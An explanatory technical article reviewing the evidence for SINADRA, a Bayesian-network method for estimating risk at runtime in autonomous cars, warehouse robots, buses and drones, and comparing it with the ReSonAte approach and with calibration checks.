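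BMW used Bayesian networks to assess risk while designing its approved system, which drives in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h. Engineers start from an acceptable injury rate and calculate how often the car may behave dangerously. Suppose a scenario arises once in 100 hours, dangerous behaviour leads to a collision half the time, and 2% of collisions cause an injury. To stay below 10⁻⁹ injuries per hour, the car may then behave dangerously in at most one such scenario in 100,000. This limit becomes a design requirement, and the designers check that the car meets it through tests and many simulated drives.

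BMW's approach also has modelling problems. Where several probabilities share a cause, the framework calls for cautious estimates, a more detailed model or a division into narrower scenarios. BMW acknowledges that no known method is guaranteed to find every hazard. It reduces the problem by limiting where the system operates, and it monitors the cars in use so that it can switch the system off on particular stretches of road if necessary.

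The approval therefore supports SINADRA only indirectly. It shows that a manufacturer can use Bayesian networks in the safety work for an approved car when its engineers have time to test the results and correct them before release, whereas SINADRA would use its estimate within moments, in traffic that its engineers may never have recorded.

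## What have the tests shown?

Fraunhofer IESE and its partners have tried SINADRA on simulated cars, warehouse robots, a bus and drones. The published figures mostly measure how quickly or smoothly the machines did their jobs. There is much less evidence on whether the risk estimates were right.

### Braking risk in a simulator

Reich and colleagues presented their CARLA demonstration as an example of how to use their Python component, and Schneider and colleagues later called it a proof of concept. The paper's abstract gives no accuracy, false-alarm rate, computing time or effect on how the car drove. The demonstration therefore establishes little more than that the four stages run together on simulated traffic.

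Even a good accuracy figure from such a test might not show how well the network predicts real drivers' behaviour. If a developer makes the simulated front car brake hard for 60% of crossing pedestrians, and the network's table contains 0.6, the two will match no matter how often real drivers brake hard.

### Robots among warehouse workers

The best-known figure for SINADRA comes from a project with the Japanese company Hitachi on mobile robots that share a floor with people. *Engineering Dynamic Risk and Capability Models to Improve Cooperation Efficiency* (Reich, Gerber and colleagues, 2022) describes two existing safety concepts. In one, the operator keeps robots and workers in separate areas. In the other, the robot stops whenever its planned path overlaps a risk area around a worker, which is based on a worst-case assumption about where that worker might go.

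The second concept can make a robot stop unnecessarily. In an example with invented numbers, a robot following a worker down an aisle needs 1 s and 1 m to stop. If the worker turned round and walked towards it at 1.6 m/s, they would cover 1.6 m in that time, so the robot has to stop whenever the gap is below 2.6 m. If the worker only halted, a gap of 1 m would be enough. A risk model that can estimate how likely the worker is to turn round would often let the robot keep moving. According to Fraunhofer, the system can estimate this from the worker's current task or from how people have moved at that spot before.

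Fraunhofer IESE evaluated the approach in simulation and reports a predicted 20% cut in the robots' movement time in scenarios where robots and people move in similar directions. Over the same distance, that means a 25% higher average speed. If such encounters took up 30% of a robot's movement time and nothing else changed, its total movement time would fall by 6%. Time spent loading or waiting for orders would not fall. Head-on encounters probably offer less to gain, because the worker really is approaching the robot.

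The project combined SINADRA with ConSerts, so the 20% is their joint result. A robot could go faster because the worker is unlikely to step into its path or because its own sensors and brakes are working properly, and the published figure doesn't separate these two effects.

The 20% figure also measures efficiency rather than safety, since a robot that ignored workers altogether would save even more time. Fraunhofer IESE speaks of "guaranteed safety" but gives no count of collisions or near misses. The case for safety rests instead on the engineering process. Schneider and colleagues explain that the project formally traced the SINADRA models back to the safety analysis done at design time. This justifies the choice of risk factors but not the models' probabilities.

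Rasmus Adler, who managed the LOPAAS project at Fraunhofer IESE, said in August 2023 that the approach works very well in simple environments like warehouses, and that Hitachi planned to equip its driverless forklifts with it. These are a developer's judgement and a customer's plan, but the approach could plausibly work better in warehouses than on roads, because a warehouse operator knows who is on the floor and what job each person is doing.

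### Buses at pedestrian crossings

Another Hitachi project ran SINADRA on real hardware, using an autonomous shuttle bus and a bus rapid transit system, to address how the vehicles should respond to people standing near a crossing. Fraunhofer IESE says the original safety parameters allowed for a pedestrian who might suddenly move as fast as an Olympic gold medallist. If someone were standing 5 m from the bus's path, they could reach it in half a second by sprinting at 10 m/s, so the bus would have to wait. Walking at 1.4 m/s, they would need about 3.6 s, by which time the bus may have passed.

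IESE modelled how a human driver judges pedestrians, and SINADRA used the model to adjust the parameters to the situation. ConSerts dealt with the bus's own limitations, which might include a camera that works poorly in low sun. Hitachi contributed its Symbiotic Safety method. The partners tested the whole system in simulation and then in a closed area on Hitachi's campus in Japan. They found that the bus no longer had to wait at a crossing every time it met a pedestrian.

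This is the most realistic of the road tests, because a physical system had to perceive people and act on the result. IESE's account of it gives no numbers, such as how many crossings there were, how many unnecessary stops the bus made before and after, or how often it went when it should have waited. Without the last number, fewer stops could mean better predictions or more risk-taking by the bus. A closed test area is also an easy setting, since the people in it usually know that a test is going on.

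A project in Kaiserslautern had similar aims. RRLab's *Dynamic Risk Managment for Autonomous Vehicles in Pedestrian Zones* describes a plan to combine behaviour and risk models from IESE and the university's robotics laboratory, and to test them in simulation and on an autonomous shuttle bus. It doesn't name SINADRA and reports no results, so it doesn't yet add to the evidence.

### Letting the planner use the probabilities

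In the bus project, SINADRA adjusted parameters. *Stochastic MPC with Situation-Aware Dynamic Risk Assessment for Autonomous Driving* (2023) gives its probabilities directly to the software that plans the car's motion. Model predictive control (MPC) works out the best sequence of control actions for the next few seconds, carries out the first of them, and then plans again from the new position. The stochastic version treats the forecast as uncertain. It obeys a chance constraint, which has the general form:

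P(the plan breaks a safety limit) ≤ ε

The designer picks ε, and a SINADRA network supplies the probabilities of what a nearby road user will do.

In the worked example, the two cars are 15 m apart at 20 m/s. With ε set to 2%, the planner can keep that gap when nobody is in view, because the probability of a collision is 0.8%. When a pedestrian approaches, the probability rises to 4.1%, and the planner has to slow the car or drop back to 18.3 m, the gap needed for the hardest braking in the model. A planner that always assumed the hardest braking would keep 18.3 m even on an empty street.

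The paper reports less conservative driving with no additional safety violations. For cars, this is the most useful finding because it covers both performance and safety, while the Hitachi figure covers only one of them. However, an emergency braking assistant backed up the planner and took over if a constraint was broken. The safety result therefore reflects both systems, and the assistant may have compensated for some wrong probabilities.

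The paper also proposes making the probability that the brake steps in a design parameter, which the manufacturer, or possibly the car's owner, could tune. But the setting matches the real risk only if the network's probabilities are correct. Suppose that front drivers brake hard with probability 0.1 when nobody is in view, but the network estimates 0.026. The true probability of a collision at 15 m is then 3%, which exceeds the planner's 2% limit, although the planner calculates a value well below that limit.

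### Drones searching for people

For the SESAME project, Nikolaou and colleagues fitted several monitoring tools to a system of three search-and-rescue drones and tested it in simulations and in the field.

ConSerts integrated the tools. Each drone's certificate selected a response based on the accuracy of the drone's position estimate and the reliability of its propulsion, communication and power supply. Responses ranged from taking on extra tasks to making an emergency landing. A mission-level decider then determined whether the remaining drones could finish the search. In one test, the team sent a drone falsified messages. A security monitor detected the attack, and the ConSerts switched the drone to a mode in which a neighbouring drone helped it land without GPS.

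In the test that involved SINADRA, the team set a limit of 90% on the uncertainty of the software that detects people. At high altitude, the uncertainty exceeded the limit, so the drone descended. The uncertainty then fell to about 75%, and the accuracy of the search reached 99.8%.

The paper gives no accuracy for the higher altitude, so the size of the improvement is unknown. It also doesn't compare the results with those of a drone that always searches from a lower altitude. People look bigger from there, so that fixed rule might have worked equally well, though the drone would have covered less ground.

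SINADRA's contribution to the result is even harder to determine. SafeML, which measures how much the camera images differ from the training images, and DeepKnowledge, which examines activity inside the neural network, also contributed. The uncertainty from all three exceeded 90%, so either of the other tools alone might have made the drone descend. The paper introduces SINADRA as the tool that estimates how serious it would be to miss a person, but in the results it appears as another source of uncertainty values, and it is missing from the list of tools under evaluation.

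The study's other prominent result, an increase in drone availability, came from a component called SafeDrones, not from SINADRA. One drone's battery overheated after 250 s and its charge dropped from 80% to 40%. Without the new tools, the drone returned to base for a replacement, and availability was 80%. With them, it finished the mission, and availability was about 91%. SafeDrones estimated the probability that the drone would fail, and the team allowed the flight to continue until that probability reached 0.9, which happened about when the mission ended. That limit may be acceptable over an empty field, but it would be alarming for anything flying above people.

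### Whether 5% means 5%

In the altitude test, the software was 99.8% accurate despite an uncertainty of 75%, so the uncertainty value must be some kind of score rather than the probability of a mistake. Such a score is good enough for a rule like "fly lower when it gets high", provided that higher scores go with more mistakes. But a car that multiplies a probability by a severity and compares the product with a limit needs calibrated probabilities, meaning that about 5% of the situations that the monitor rates at 5% collision risk should end in a collision.

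To check this, testers sort situations by estimated risk and count what happened in each group. Here is an invented result:

| Estimated risk | Situations | Collisions expected | Collisions observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 104 |
| 5% | 1,000 | 50 | 47 |
| 10% | 200 | 20 | 38 |

Chance alone easily explains the differences in the first two rows. At a true rate of 5%, 1,000 situations would usually produce between about 36 and 64 collisions. But in the last row, a true rate of 10% would hardly ever produce 38 collisions in 200 situations, so this monitor underestimates the risk where it matters most. A test with only 20 situations in that row would have been too small to show this.

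The car must also not act on the risk estimate during such a test. If it slows down whenever the estimated risk is high, it prevents the collisions that would have confirmed the estimate, and an accurate monitor then looks like one that overestimates risk.

Calibration isn't enough either. If 2% of all situations end in a collision, a monitor that always outputs 2% is perfectly calibrated but useless, because it can't distinguish dangerous situations from safe ones. A dynamic estimate is worth computing during the drive only if it predicts collisions better than that constant.

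### A rival that made the comparison

Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ReSonAte*, ran both checks in CARLA, the simulator that Reich and colleagues used in the same year. Their method starts from a bow-tie diagram, which safety engineers draw to trace how a threat can lead to an accident and which barriers stand in the way. For their simulated car, the threats were crossing pedestrians and other vehicles in its path. One barrier was the neural network that drives the car and should slow it in time. The other was an automatic emergency brake. In simplified form, the rate of collisions is:

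R(collision) = R(threats) × (1 − p) × (1 − q)

Here p and q are the probabilities that the driving network and the emergency brake succeed. Both change during the drive. A blurred or blocked camera lowers p, heavy rain lowers q, and a failed radar reduces q to zero. With two threats a minute, p = 0.9 and q = 0.8, the expected rate is 0.04 collisions per minute. If a blurred camera lowers p to 0.5, the rate rises to 0.2.

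Hartsell and colleagues estimated p by simulating 300 scenes in which a slow or stationary vehicle was the only threat and counting how often the driving network let the car approach it too fast. They then compared estimated and actual collisions in 608 further runs. The two correlated strongly, and they matched well when the estimate was at most one collision per minute. Above that, the method tended to overestimate, which is safer than underestimating.

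They also tested the method against a constant estimate of 0.829 collisions per minute, the average over all the runs. This gave the constant an advantage, since nobody could have known the average beforehand. The changing estimates still fit the data better, with a log-likelihood of −709.8 against −740.7. They made the observed collisions about 26 trillion times more probable over all 608 runs, which comes to about 5% per run. The estimates clearly contain information about the risk, but on any one drive they were only slightly better than the constant.

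The risk calculation took 0.3 ms. The monitors that supplied its inputs took far longer, and raised the time for each cycle from 0.024 s to 0.217 s. At 20 m/s, a car travels more than 4 m in 0.217 s.

These results don't apply directly to SINADRA, because in the CARLA example ReSonAte estimates how likely the car's own safeguards are to fail. None of the conditions it tracks would indicate that the driver ahead is about to brake for someone at the kerb. The test was also easier because crashes were frequent. At 0.829 collisions per minute, more than half of one-minute drives would include a crash, so the 608 runs produced plenty. Hartsell and colleagues point out that accidents in a finished product would come from rare combinations of conditions, which random sampling seldom finds. Still, they showed that researchers can check a runtime risk estimate against outcomes in the simulator that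 SINADRA's developers were already using.

A risk model learned from data still needs such a check. *LADRI* (Patel and Liggesmeyer, 2024) replaced the Bayesian network with neural networks that estimate severity and controllability from radar, lidar, wheel-speed and pedal data. This needs less expert input than SINADRA, but an engineer can't read the result as a table of probabilities, and Patel and Liggesmeyer name the lack of explanations as a limitation.

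Reich and his colleagues tested the method in a driving simulator with two faults: a car accelerating by itself behind another travelling at a steady 60 km/h, and a car braking for no reason with a vehicle behind it. The risk indicator rose as the situations became critical, and they concluded that it predicted dynamic risk accurately. They did not report an error rate or compare the indicator with collisions. In both scenarios the danger was also visible in the cars' speeds and the distance between them, so time to collision (TTC) would have responded too.
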